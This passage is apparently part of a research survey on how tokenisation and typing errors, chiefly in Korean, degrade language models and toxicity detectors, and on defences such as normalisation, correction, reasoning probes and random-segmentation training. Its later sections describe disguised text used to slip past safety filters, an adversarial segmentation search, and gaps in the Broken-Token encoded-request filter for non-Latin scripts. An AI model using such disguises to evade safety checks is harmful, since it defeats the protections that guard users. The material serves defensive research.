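Scores fell somewhat less for larger models. On mathematics, random segmentation lowered the score of the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 by 21.1 per cent and that of the 14-billion version by 16.2 per cent.

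Re-segmentation can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, although Ghosh and Jyothi note that the evidence for this is only in English.

### Does the script decide how much a model loses?

Splitting text more finely makes it longer, and the extra length alone could lower a model's accuracy. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions using only segmentations of nearly the same length as the canonical one. The table shows accuracy in selected languages for segmentations at most 5 per cent longer. The scores appear to be Qwen3's, since they match its average.

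| Language | Script | Canonical | Similar length | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 88.0% | 87.9% | −0.1 |
| French | Latin | 80.9% | 81.3% | +0.4 |
| German | Latin | 83.0% | 81.5% | −1.5 |
| Hungarian | Latin | 78.9% | 71.1% | −7.8 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 82.9% | 81.1% | −1.8 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 66.9% | 62.5% | −4.4 |
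| Arabic | Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% | −5.3 |

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that the performance gap largely persists when segmentations are kept to a similar length, but their figures support a weaker claim. Over the 24 languages they list, the average loss is 2.8 points, or just under 4 per cent, which is less than half the 8.5 per cent lost when segmentations could be any length. This doesn't prove that length caused the difference, because a segmentation of similar length also keeps more of the original tokens.

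The losses don't follow the boundaries between scripts. Hungarian, in the Latin alphabet, lost more than Arabic or Hindi, while Chinese lost almost nothing.

The results for Llama are even harder to explain by script. Its accuracy on the science questions fell sharply in German and French as the segmentation became finer, even though both languages use the Latin alphabet and are common in training data. Qwen3's accuracy in French remained stable under the same segmentation, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the language.

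Ghosh and Jyothi give task results for Korean and Japanese only in graphs, but they describe results for both languages in a sentence retrieval test. They took a model's hidden state at the end of a sentence and searched for the closest match among sentences in another language. If that was the translation, the model had represented the two sentences similarly. Widely used European languages had the best results with canonical tokens and the largest losses with other segmentations. Chinese, Japanese and Korean generally lost less when the text was split into single characters, and Thai was the most sensitive.

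The length of the usual tokens probably explains much of this pattern. A long German word may take two or three tokens, but a dozen when split into letters, while a two-character Chinese word can only become two tokens. Korean is closer to Chinese, since an average Korean token covers little more than one syllable. Zheng and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 are consistent with this explanation. Character-level segmentation lowered the model's score by 4.6 per cent on Chinese exam questions and 2.5 per cent on Chinese mathematics, but by about 10 per cent on similar tests in English.

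Korean may therefore do well in these tests partly because they stop at the syllable and don't split it into bytes.

### Is fragmentation the cause?

Ghosh and Jyothi attribute the differences between languages mainly to fragmentation. They tested whether fragmentation predicts a correct answer to individual science questions after re-segmentation, controlling for whether the model answered correctly before. In English, the odds of a correct answer were about a third as high with one more token per word. The odds fell almost as much in Chinese, but only by about 13 per cent in Basque and 14 per cent in Italian. Questions with rare words also tend to have more tokens, so some of the effect may be due to the words themselves.

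Re-segmentation can change little in text that a tokeniser already splits almost into characters. Ghosh and Jyothi's main comparison therefore leaves out the nine languages that Qwen3's tokeniser splits this way. A typical sentence in Gujarati, one of the nine, has about 13 valid segmentations with Qwen3's vocabulary and about 10⁶⁰ with Gemma 3's.

On the science questions, averaged across seven of these languages, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 47.8 per cent with canonical tokens to 43.6 per cent with single characters, while Gemma's fell from 53.9 to 40.9 per cent. Qwen3 looks more robust only because its canonical tokens are already small, and it starts from a lower score. A small drop in accuracy can therefore mean that a tokeniser works poorly for a language.

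Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they have not separated fragmentation from other possible causes, such as the amount of training text in each language. Their attempt to reduce the losses doesn't settle the question either. They trained Qwen3 further on 1,116 science questions in English, using either 30 identical copies of each question or 30 copies with a mix of segmentations. The table shows its accuracy across all the languages:

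| Further training | Canonical | Random | Character-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% |
| 30 copies, canonical tokens | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| 30 copies, mixed segmentations | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% |

The mixed training, which Ghosh and Jyothi call an effective remedy, helped in languages other than English, but repeating the questions also produced most of the improvement on canonical text. The gap between canonical and character-level text was 12.3 points before training and 12.6 after. Training a model from the start on random segmentations might help more.

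### Same altered text, different tokenisers

The second way to isolate the effect of tokenisation is to train a separate model for each tokeniser, which takes much more compute. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, starting values and mix of training data, but a different existing tokeniser for each.

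The researchers tested the models on simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. They chose questions that most of the models could answer, and native speakers altered them in realistic ways. In Turkish, for example, someone using an English keyboard may type *s* for *ş*. In Farsi, which uses the Arabic script, a writer may add or omit optional vowel marks.

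Some tokenisers made models substantially more robust than others did. Two unusual ones did best: ByT5's, which splits everything into bytes, and TokenMonster, which looks ahead before choosing a token. Because the text was the same for every model, this is good evidence that tokenisation causes part of the damage. The byte model's result can't be explained by it having seen more text, because each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which came to 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5's tokeniser and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's.

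Typing errors and similar noise did more harm in the other languages than in English, but this may be because the models knew English better. English made up 40 per cent of the training tokens, and each of the other languages only 15 per cent. The test also includes no Korean, and its models are tiny by current standards, although Altıntaş and colleagues report that the differences between tokenisers persist in larger ones.

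### What share of the Korean losses could this explain?

No published test appears to have measured how much of the loss from Korean typing errors comes from the altered text and how much from the altered tokens. Combining two sets of results gives a very rough estimate. In Lee and Lee's experiment, substituted letters lowered a small Qwen3 model's score on Korean exam questions by 7.3 per cent. At the error rates they used, about 37 per cent of three-syllable words would contain an error on average. In Ghosh and Jyothi's experiment, re-segmenting every word lowered a larger Qwen3 model's score on general-knowledge questions by 9.0 per cent.

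If the loss is proportional to the number of affected words, re-segmenting 37 per cent of them would cause a loss of about 3.3 per cent, a little under half the loss from the typing errors. The true share could be quite different, because the 9.0 per cent figure is an average over many languages and the two models differ in size. The estimate also ignores syllables that the tokeniser splits into bytes.

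A direct test would need three versions of each question. With the byte tokens from the running example, they would look like this:

| Version | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 감기가 | 감기, 가 |
| Clean text in small pieces | 감기가 | EA, B0, 90, 기, 가 |
| Misspelt | 검기가 | EA, B2, 80, 기, 가 |

Suppose a model scored 50, 48 and 45 per cent on the three versions. The first two differ only in their tokens, so broken tokens would account for 2 of the 5 lost points. The other 3 would come from the wrong vowel, which changes what the pieces spell. Jang and colleagues made a similar comparison by forcing tokenisers to cut mixed-script phrases at character boundaries, but they did not use misspelt Korean.

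### Typing errors in other languages

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest study of ordinary mistakes in several scripts. Their program, MulTypo, imitates typing on the keyboards of 12 languages. It picks a word, with a higher chance of picking longer ones, and then replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps letters. The replacement and inserted letters come from neighbouring keys. MulTypo never changes the first letter of a word, and it leaves numbers unchanged because a wrong number could change the correct answer.

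Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models from three families on reading comprehension, general knowledge, logical inference, mathematics and translation. The table shows the share of its score that each model family lost with one error per ten words. It covers only the eight languages with at least three datasets in the study.

| Language | Script | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 2.0% gain | 5.6% | 3.0% |
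| German | Latin | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | Latin | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | Greek | 0.2% gain | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models cope best in languages that use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training data. The averages fit this conclusion, but there are many exceptions. Models did about as well in Greek as in German. Russian has plenty of training data but was among the worst languages for Gemma and OLMo, while Qwen did better in Russian than in English. Hindi is the only language not written in the Latin alphabet that had consistently large losses.

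Small differences in the table are unreliable. Gemma appeared to improve in English, which suggests that differences of a couple of per cent may be due to chance. The languages also had different sets of tasks, and typing errors affect some tasks much more than others.

Percentages also exaggerate losses when a model's starting score is low. Qwen's score fell from 38.3 to 31.6 in Bengali and from 62.3 to 58.8 in English. The Bengali loss was three times the English loss in percentage terms, but only about twice as large in points.

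These errors change both the text and its tokens, so the study can't show how much of the difference is due to tokenisation. It also leaves out Korean, Chinese and Japanese. MulTypo doesn't support Chinese because it would have to imitate mistakes in both typing pinyin and choosing characters.

### Equal error rates are not equal damage

Comparing scripts also requires applying the same amount of damage to each. The damage from a fixed error rate depends on which units are counted. The table shows one small change to the word for "a cold" in four languages. "Characters" means the units that a reader sees.

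| Language | Change | Characters altered | Letter keys altered | Bytes altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | cold → cild | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Korean | 감기 → 검기 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Hindi | सर्दी → सर्दि | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Chinese | 感冒 → 敢冒 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

The Korean change is twice as large as the English one in characters, but smaller in keys. In Chinese, the user typed *ganmao* correctly and picked a wrong character with the same sound, so no letter key is wrong. The Hindi and Korean changes are the same size in characters and in keys, but the Korean one is more than twice as large in bytes.

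An experiment that alters characters at the same rate in each script also damages a larger share of words in English than in Korean or Chinese. If a program alters 10 per cent of characters at random, it damages about 41 per cent of five-letter English words, 27 per cent of three-syllable Korean words and 19 per cent of two-character Chinese words. Counting by words, as Zhao and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but the damage to each word then varies. One wrong letter leaves most of a long word intact, while one wrong character in Chinese replaces half of a typical word.

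Comparisons between studies have the same problem. Even Lee and Lee's lowest rate damages about 14 per cent of three-syllable words, which is more than the lowest rate in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, so the losses in the two studies are not directly comparable.

It would be better to hold readability constant. Researchers could translate the same passages into several languages, damage them at several rates and ask native speakers to restore the words. For each language, they would find the rate at which readers still recover, say, 95 per cent of the words, and compare the models at those rates. A larger loss in Korean than in English would mean that the gap between models and readers is wider in Korean. Measuring scores in points above chance would keep a low starting score from distorting the comparison.

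Existing studies offer only parts of this. In KOTOX, people restored disguised sentences, but only in Korean. Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language whether the errors looked natural, not whether the text was readable. Readability needs to be measured separately because errors can affect people and models differently. In Lee and Lee's test, for example, missing spaces hardly affected the models, although the researchers describe them as disruptive for human readers.

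## Can damaged text be repaired, or models trained to read it?

Developers can make a model more robust without replacing its tokeniser. They can clean up the characters before tokenisation, run the text through a spelling corrector, warn the model about errors or make it reason for longer. They can also change how they train the model, or block suspicious messages before they reach it.

### What normalisation can undo

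Normalisation is the cheapest of these defences because it only applies fixed rules. The Unicode mappings give these results for damaged versions of 감기가:

| Text | What happened to it | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 감기가, stored as conjoining jamo | Different encoding | 감기가 | 감기가 |
| ㄱㅏㅁ기가 | Block split up | unchanged | 가ㅁ기가 |
| ㄱㅁㅏ기가 | Letters transposed | unchanged | ㄱ마기가 |
| ㄱ감기가 | Letter repeated | unchanged | ㄱ감기가 |
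| 검기가 | Vowel swapped | unchanged | unchanged |
| 가기가 | Final lost | unchanged | unchanged |

Only the first version comes out right. NFKC also changes the stray consonants it leaves behind from compatibility jamo to conjoining jamo, which look much the same but have different code points.

This difference caused scoring errors in *KoGEC* (Kim, Jeong and Song, 2025), which presents a system that corrects Korean grammar. The test data stored stand-alone letters, such as the ones Koreans type for laughter, as compatibility jamo, but the system wrote them as conjoining jamo. The scoring program therefore counted letters that looked right as errors. Normalising the output raised one version's score by 3.12 points out of 100. A filter that compares messages with a list of forbidden words also needs to normalise both.

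A program written for Korean could use the Hangul formula to join loose letters into blocks, which would fully restore ㄱㅏㅁ기가. But it would have to identify which letters belong in a block. In 가ㅌ은, the ㅌ has been separated from the first syllable of 같은 ("like"), and joining it to the preceding syllable restores the word. In 나ㅅ사, an example from Lee and Lee, the ㅅ is a surplus letter in 나사 ("screw"), and the same rule would produce the meaningless 낫사. The rule would also attach letters that represent laughter in chat messages to the preceding word.

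A fixed rule cannot repair 검기가 either, because only the context shows which syllable the writer meant. A program that always replaced 검 with 감 would turn 검사 ("inspection") into 감사 ("thanks").

### Correcting the text first

KoGEC uses context by treating correction as translation. Kim and colleagues started from NLLB, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, and added corrected Korean as an extra "language". They trained the model on about 520,000 pairs of original and corrected sentences, most of them from social media. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. The 3.3-billion-parameter version scored 85.7 out of 100, compared with 75.0 for GPT-4o. The test sentences came from the same two collections as the training data, which gave KoGEC an advantage.

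Kim and colleagues left out one collection's section on typing errors because it paired the same correct sentence with several slightly different faulty ones. They feared that the model would overfit to those sentences.

When Lee and Lee ran KoGEC on exam questions with jamo errors, they found three kinds of result:

- **Repaired.** KoGEC removed two stray letters from a question about the cost of tangible assets.
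- **Left unchanged.** A question about stock dividends had lost four final consonants, which turned 설명 ("description") into 서명 ("signature"). KoGEC did not correct any of them.
- **Rewritten with a different meaning.** A badly damaged question about accounting information came back as a fluent question about information.

Lee and Lee give one example of each and don't count how often each occurred. The accuracy of the models that answered the corrected questions shows the overall effect. The table gives percentage accuracy on the KMMLU exam questions. The damaged columns are averages over the four types of jamo error, and the last column is for a prompt with a warning about typing errors.

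| Model | Clean | Damaged | Damaged, then corrected | Damaged, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.4B | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.9 | 39.4 |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 47.2 | 43.4 | 43.2 | 43.1 |
| A.X Light | 49.5 | 46.6 | 45.5 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5 | 47.2 | 46.9 | 46.3 |

Correction with KoGEC lowered accuracy in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and jamo error. The largest loss was 2.2 points, for A.X Light on transposed letters, and the largest gain was 0.5. KoGEC changed accuracy on clean exam questions by at most 0.1 points, so the losses come from its changes to damaged ones. On mathematics problems it failed completely, returning empty or endlessly repeating text even when the problem had no errors.

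This is a poor result for KoGEC, but other correctors might do better. KoGEC was not trained on the section on typing errors, and its tokeniser is poorly suited to Korean. NLLB's vocabulary has 6,789 Korean tokens, and about 5 per cent of the sentence pairs contained "unknown" tokens. Kim and colleagues tried adding the missing syllables to the vocabulary, but this made the model worse. Lee and Lee also do not specify which version of KoGEC they used, and the smaller one, with 600 million parameters, had a BLEU score of only 58.2.

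### Warning the model

The warning said that the question might contain Korean typing errors and instructed the model to work out the intended meaning, but still answer with a single letter. It changed the two EXAONE models' accuracy by at most half a point on any type of error. Qwen3 lost about a point on every type of jamo error. A.X Light gained 0.4 to 0.8 points on questions with errors, but it gained 1.3 on clean questions, so the new wording seems to have helped the model in general.

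The warning cut Qwen3's accuracy on clean mathematics problems from 34.0 to 18.0 per cent. Its accuracy on damaged ones fell by about as much, so the prompt itself must have disrupted the model's answers. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang and colleagues found that warnings about disguised characters made little difference in Chinese either.

### Reasoning only when it seems necessary

Letting a model reason step by step helped more, but it takes many more tokens. Lee and Lee allowed up to 1,024 tokens for reasoning, compared with 8 for a direct answer. To reduce the cost, they developed Typo-Aware Chain-of-Thought (TACoT), which uses the probe that detects typing errors in a model's hidden state:

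1. The model reads the question, and the probe estimates the probability that it contains a typing error.
2. If the probability reaches a set threshold, the model reasons step by step before answering.
3. Otherwise, it answers at once.

Lee and Lee chose the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is the share of damaged questions that the probe flags minus the share of clean questions that it wrongly flags. For example, a threshold that catches 85 per cent of damaged questions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones would have a J of 0.75, while a lower threshold that catches 95 per cent but wrongly flags 30 per cent would have a J of 0.65. They set the threshold using only about 70 examples from the general-knowledge questions that they also used to train the probe.

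The table compares the three ways of answering, again on the exam questions and with damaged text averaged over the four jamo errors:

| Model | Clean: direct | Clean: always reasoning | Clean: TACoT | Damaged: direct | Damaged: always reasoning | Damaged: TACoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.4B | 41.9 | 45.2 | 42.6 | 39.3 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 47.2 | 49.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 | 46.6 | 46.2 |
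| A.X Light | 49.5 | 57.1 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5 | 53.7 | 50.6 | 47.2 | 48.5 | 48.0 |

On damaged questions, TACoT kept 57 to 87 per cent of the improvement from always reasoning. It shortened the output by about 37 per cent on average, with reductions ranging from 26 per cent for the smaller EXAONE to 49 per cent for A.X Light. The reduction should be larger in ordinary use, where fewer questions contain errors.

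On clean questions, TACoT loses nearly all the benefit of reasoning, which was 7.6 points for A.X Light. With TACoT, all four models did better on questions with repeated letters than on the same questions without errors, because the errors prompted them to reason.

To check whether the gains came from the probe's choices or just from reasoning more often, Lee and Lee compared the probe with a random selection of the same number of questions. They used only the 7,311 questions that all four models answered correctly when the text was clean. At the lowest error rate, the probe's choices were no better than random ones for three of the models. At the highest rate, they were better by 0.8 to 2.3 points. Every question in this comparison was damaged, so it tests whether the probe finds the questions that most need reasoning, but not how much the method gains by telling damaged questions from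 clean ones.

### Does reasoning repair the damage?

If step-by-step reasoning undid the errors, it should shrink the gap between scores on clean and damaged questions. The table shows how many points each model lost on the exam questions and the mathematics problems when letters were transposed, with the ordinary prompt and with a step-by-step reasoning prompt.

| Model | Exam: ordinary prompt | Exam: reasoning | Maths: ordinary prompt | Maths: reasoning |
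|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.4B | 3.5 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 5.8 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| A.X Light | 3.3 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.1 |

The gap widened in six of the eight comparisons, and no model's gap shrank on both tests. It widened partly because scores were higher, and a model that answers more questions correctly has more correct answers to lose. In mathematics, the two EXAONE models and A.X Light lost nearly the same share of their score with either prompt. Reasoning evidently makes these models better at answering questions in general but repairs little of the damage.

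The paper's examples of success fit this explanation. One question, with several final consonants missing, asks for the error in centimetres on a 2-kilometre survey route, given an error of 1/5,000 of the length. EXAONE 7.8B first answered 0.4 centimetres, then 40 centimetres after reasoning. The correct answer is 40 centimetres, or 0.4 metres, so the model probably understood the question the first time but got the units wrong.

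In another example, the question about the plotter, transposition had broken several words into separate letters. Qwen3 wrote out the intended question in correct Korean and then chose the right answer. Such repairs were too rare to close the gap. Models built to reason at length may manage them more often, but Lee and Lee did not test TACoT on any model with more than 7.8 billion parameters.

### Listening to the early layers

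Before large language models were doing much of this work, researchers tried to make small toxicity detectors more robust by changing which layers the detectors use. A BERT classifier puts a special marker in front of the text. Each of its 12 layers updates the list of numbers that represents the marker, and the classifier normally decides from the last layer's list alone. In *Don't be a Fool*, Yu, Choi and Kim (2024) combined the lists from several layers instead. They reasoned that the early layers stay closer to the tokens, while the last ones represent whether the comment is offensive.

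They tried four ways of combining, or pooling, the lists: averaging all 12, taking the largest value in each position, learning a weight for each layer, and adding the first layer's list to the last layer's (*h* = *h*₁ + *h*₁₂).

The detectors trained on unaltered comments from KoLD and K-HATERS. Yu and colleagues then altered 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the words in the test comments, using three groups of changes. Applied to 감기가, they look like this:

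- **Insertion** adds a symbol, a space or a burst of laughter, as in 감@기가 or 감ㅋㅋㅋ기가.
- **Copying** repeats a letter in a neighbouring or new syllable, as in 감긱가 or 가암기가.
- **Splitting** detaches the final consonant or breaks up the whole block, as in 가ㅁ기가 or ㄱㅏㅁ기가.

The table shows macro F1 for KLUE-BERT and for KCBERT, which had already seen many online comments, each with the pooling method that suited it best:

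| Detector | Unaltered | 30% of words | 60% of words | 90% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLUE-BERT | 78.6 | 75.2 | 68.0 | 62.4 |
| KLUE-BERT, first and last layers | 79.2 | 77.0 | 71.2 | 65.5 |
| KCBERT | 79.6 | 77.2 | 71.3 | 67.0 |
| KCBERT, largest values | 80.2 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.1 |

With 90 per cent of the words altered, KLUE-BERT lost 16.2 points, and pooling recovered 3.1 of them. The gain is modest, but pooling works by adding two layers together, which requires no extra training data or new parameters.

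The benefit depends on the model. Taking the largest values worked best for KCBERT but slightly lowered KLUE-BERT's score at the highest rate, and no form of pooling helped DeBERTaV3, a newer design, very much. A developer would have to test several pooling methods on altered text to choose one, which weakens the claim that the defence works without knowledge of the attack.

Splitting syllables did the most harm. With 60 per cent of the words altered, KLUE-BERT scored 70.7 on insertions, 70.3 on copied letters and 65.7 on split syllables. Pooling raised these scores to 72.5, 72.3 and 68.0. KLUE-BERT's tokeniser can turn a word containing a split syllable into an "unknown" token, which pooling cannot undo. Further training restored much more of the lost performance in the KOTOX experiments than pooling did here, but those experiments used the same kinds of disguise in training and testing.

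### Training on random segmentations

Tokenisers often split altered text in ways that are unfamiliar to a model, so another approach is to train the model on such splits. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that was randomly split into tokens. One existing method, StochasTok, replaces a token with two smaller tokens that spell the same text, and repeats this a set number of times.

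StochasTok cannot reach every segmentation. For example, it cannot split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" unless "revol" or "volution" is in the vocabulary, because it has to produce one of them first. Steger and colleagues therefore also used Uniform-K, which chooses with equal probability among all segmentations at a given distance from the canonical one.

After ordinary fine-tuning on English word puzzles, such as finding the word with the most *b*'s, a Llama model with a billion parameters solved 94.0 per cent of them when the text was split into canonical tokens but only 64.2 per cent when it was split at random. When StochasTok added one split for every two tokens during training, the drop in accuracy shrank from 29.8 points to 0.5, and accuracy on canonical tokens did not fall.

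Results on the puzzles may overstate how well the method works, since splitting a word makes its letters easier to identify. With the strongest Uniform-K training, the model scored 2.8 points higher on random segmentations than on canonical ones.

Steger and colleagues also searched for the most harmful segmentation. They started from the canonical one, tried small changes to the token boundaries, kept whichever most favoured a wrong answer over the right one, and repeated. This cut accuracy from 94 to 6.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 69.6 per cent after training with Uniform-K. The attack requires feeding tokens directly to the model, because someone who can only type text into a chat window can't choose where the tokeniser splits it.

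The theory behind the method is less developed. For a simplified model with one layer, Steger and colleagues derive a limit on how far the output can move when *k* tokens change. The limit grows with √*k*, so four times as many changes can at most double it, but the proof assumes that tokens are replaced in place. It doesn't cover splitting 감기 into 감 and 기, which lengthens the text and shifts every token after it.

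For misspelt text, the most relevant evidence comes from a much smaller model, with 50 million parameters, that was trained on random segmentations from the start. On TokSuite's questions, its accuracy rose from 29.3 to 41.5 per cent on text with keyboard errors, but fell from 58.5 to 41.5 per cent on contractions. These percentages are consistent with only 41 questions of each kind, which would mean the model got five more right on keyboard errors and seven fewer on contractions. Its overall accuracy fell from 37.5 to 36.2 per cent, and it became worse at predicting ordinary text.

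The training text was English, and the experiments include no Korean. With a byte-level tokeniser, random splitting could cut 감 into the fragments EA B0 and 90, so a Korean model might learn to handle such pieces. But the pieces would still spell 감, so the model would have to see misspelt words in context to learn that 검기 can stand for 감기. The benefit also may not carry over between languages. When Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3 on varied segmentations of English questions, the gap between canonical and character-level text across 27 languages did not shrink.

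### Would a filter mistake Korean for a cipher?

The extra tokens that make altered text hard to read can also be used to detect it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter for requests that users have encoded to get them past a model's safety checks. The filter divides a message's character count by its token count and flags the message if the result is too low. In one of the paper's examples, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. When encoded with a cipher that shifts each letter three places in the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters each.

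The tests of the filter used about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, including reversed text and text with digits in place of letters. The best thresholds were 2.69 characters per token for Qwen3's tokeniser, 2.71 for Llama 3.2's, 2.81 for Gemma 3's and 2.92 for GPT-4o's. At these thresholds, the filter classified text correctly more than 99 per cent of the time for every type of encoding.

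Ordinary Korean would fail this test, since even *CHERRY*'s tokeniser, designed for Korean, averages only 1.80 characters per token. Hindi would be borderline, since Gemma 3's tokeniser averages about three Hindi letters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test either language, but they report that the filter became much less reliable when they included Chinese and Arabic.

They solve this by first identifying such text with GPT-2's tokeniser. The tokeniser often splits a non-Latin character into several tokens, each of which counts as at least one character when decoded separately. The three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") become six tokens, so the total length of the separately decoded tokens is at least twice that of the original text. For ordinary English, the two lengths are equal. A simple check of the code points would also identify the script.

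This keeps the filter from blocking ordinary Chinese or Arabic, but it leaves disguised text in those scripts unchecked. Zychlinski and Kainan chose not to address that problem because they found no firm evidence that such attacks succeed.

A separate threshold for Korean might detect some kinds of damage. With the invented vocabulary from the running example, 감기가 has 1.5 characters per token, 가기가 has 1.0, 검기가 has 0.6 and ㄱㅏㅁ기가 has 0.45. But real vocabularies contain 검 as a token, so 검기가 would score the same as 가기가, and a correctly spelt name or foreign word can score just as low. One altered word hardly changes the average of a long message. Zychlinski and Kainan deal with this by checking a few tokens at a time, but in Korean five tokens may cover only two words, so a single unusual name could trigger the filter.

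Kim and colleagues' results give some indication of how large the difference is in real Korean. Their corrected sentences averaged 1.63 tokens per word, and the faulty originals averaged 2.24. Not all of that increase comes from broken syllables, because faulty Korean often lacks spaces, and two words run together count as one word with more tokens.

Blocking every message with a low count would therefore block harmless messages that contain unusual names or chat spelling. A gentler response would be to have the model reason before it answers, as TACoT does. TACoT's probe needs the model's hidden states, which companies rarely give to customers, but anyone with the tokeniser can count tokens.

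## Are models that read letters, bytes or images harder to fool?

In a vocabulary of whole syllables, 감 and 검 are unrelated entries. Split into letters, or jamo, they are ㄱㅏㅁ and ㄱㅓㅁ. If an attacker swaps the vowel, a model that reads jamo still receives two of the three units unchanged. Every jamo is also common in training text, whereas a syllable such as 갆 hardly ever appears. Both facts should help the model cope with misspellings.

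Shared letters can be a sign that two spellings may be the same word, but they can also mislead the model, because different words such as 감기 ("a cold") and 감지 ("detection") may differ in only one jamo. The model still needs the context to decide.

### Building a syllable from its letters

Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *KOMBO*, built a Korean version of BERT that assembles jamo into syllables in the way the writing system does. It processes 감 as follows:

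1. It splits the syllable into ㄱ, ㅏ and ㅁ. A syllable without a final consonant gets an empty symbol in the last place, so every syllable has three slots.
2. It looks up a vector for each slot and uses a few small layers to adjust it to the surrounding letters.
3. It adds the vectors of ㄱ and ㅏ, because the initial and the vowel together form the upper part of the block.
4. It stacks the sum on top of the vector of ㅁ, as in the written block, and merges the two with a small learned filter.
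5. It passes the result, now one vector per syllable, to the 12 main layers.

For 검, only the vowel's vector differs at the start. The researchers trained the model to predict hidden syllables, hiding all three jamo of a syllable together. When they replaced the merging rules with general-purpose methods designed for English, average scores on three tasks fell by more than 10 points.

The researchers trained KOMBO and several ordinary BERT models on the same 6.2 GB of Korean text and compared them on KorNLI. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets about a third right. The table shows accuracy in per cent on clean text and at an error rate of 40 per cent. The paper does not specify whether the rate is a share of letters, syllables or words.

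| Model | No errors | Insertion | Substitution | Transposition | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, single jamo | 64.7 | 60.5 | 61.4 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| BERT, single syllables | 72.6 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 54.8 | 54.7 |
| BERT, subwords | 73.3 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| BERT, subwords within grammatical units | 73.8 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 54.4 | 54.9 |
| KOMBO | 73.8 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 54.5 | 54.9 |

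The last two models are equally accurate on clean text, so they are easy to compare. Substituting letters lowered KOMBO's accuracy by 5.7 points and the subword model's by 11.7. Inserting letters lowered it by 6.0 and 9.1 points, respectively. With transposed or deleted letters, both models lost about 19 points, and reading jamo brought no benefit.

Results were similar on three other tasks. On film reviews, substitutions at the same rate lowered KOMBO's score by 2.0 points and the subword model's by 3.8. On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, the scores fell by 3.4 and 7.5 points. On KorSTS, which compares a model's similarity ratings with human ones, KOMBO again did much better with substitutions but worse with transpositions. At a rate of only 20 per cent, transpositions reduced its score from 77.4 to 52.3, and the subword model's from 77.3 to 57.2.

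Transposition and deletion do almost the same damage, which is odd because transposition keeps all the letters. Kim and colleagues say only that the two errors switch a "letter" with its neighbour and drop one. If the program moved or removed whole syllables, that would explain why the losses are so large and why shared jamo made no difference. Jamo should help most with substitutions within a syllable block, which are also the most common of Lee and Lee's four jamo errors among real keyboard mistakes.

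Jamo explain only part of KOMBO's smaller loss. The BERT model that reads single syllables lost 8.0 points from substitutions, so it had about 60 per cent of KOMBO's advantage over the subword model without using jamo. With insertions, it lost slightly less than KOMBO. A model that reads single syllables has no whole-word tokens for a wrong letter to break up.

The plain jamo model lost even less from substitutions, 3.4 points, but it started 9 points lower and finished well behind KOMBO. The merging rules therefore seem to improve the model's general performance in Korean, while its tolerance of misspellings comes mostly from the small units. The experiment tested random errors in models with about 110 million parameters and did not search for the substitution that would harm KOMBO most.

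KOMBO also had the highest F1 on three datasets of offensive comments. On one of them, BEEP!, it scored 81.6, compared with 79.9 for the best subword model. Kim and colleagues call this robustness to offensive language, but they did not alter the comments. They also converted English words into Hangul beforehand, which would remove some disguises that mix scripts.

### Going below the letter

Hangul letters can be split into smaller parts. ㅋ is ㄱ with an extra stroke, and ㅏ and ㅓ consist of the same two elements in opposite order. If a model read these parts, ㄱ and ㅋ would share one, which might make the model harder to fool by swapping letters that sound similar.

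Kim and colleagues tried this with three versions of KOMBO. Splitting only the consonants takes 9 slots per syllable, splitting only the vowels takes 7, and splitting both takes 13. On clean KorNLI sentences, these versions scored 70.6, 72.1 and 66.0 per cent, compared with 73.8 for jamo. The researchers suspect that the longer sequences exceeded the input limit, so the models received less of the text. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of length than about whether strokes are useful.

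### Adding letters to an existing model

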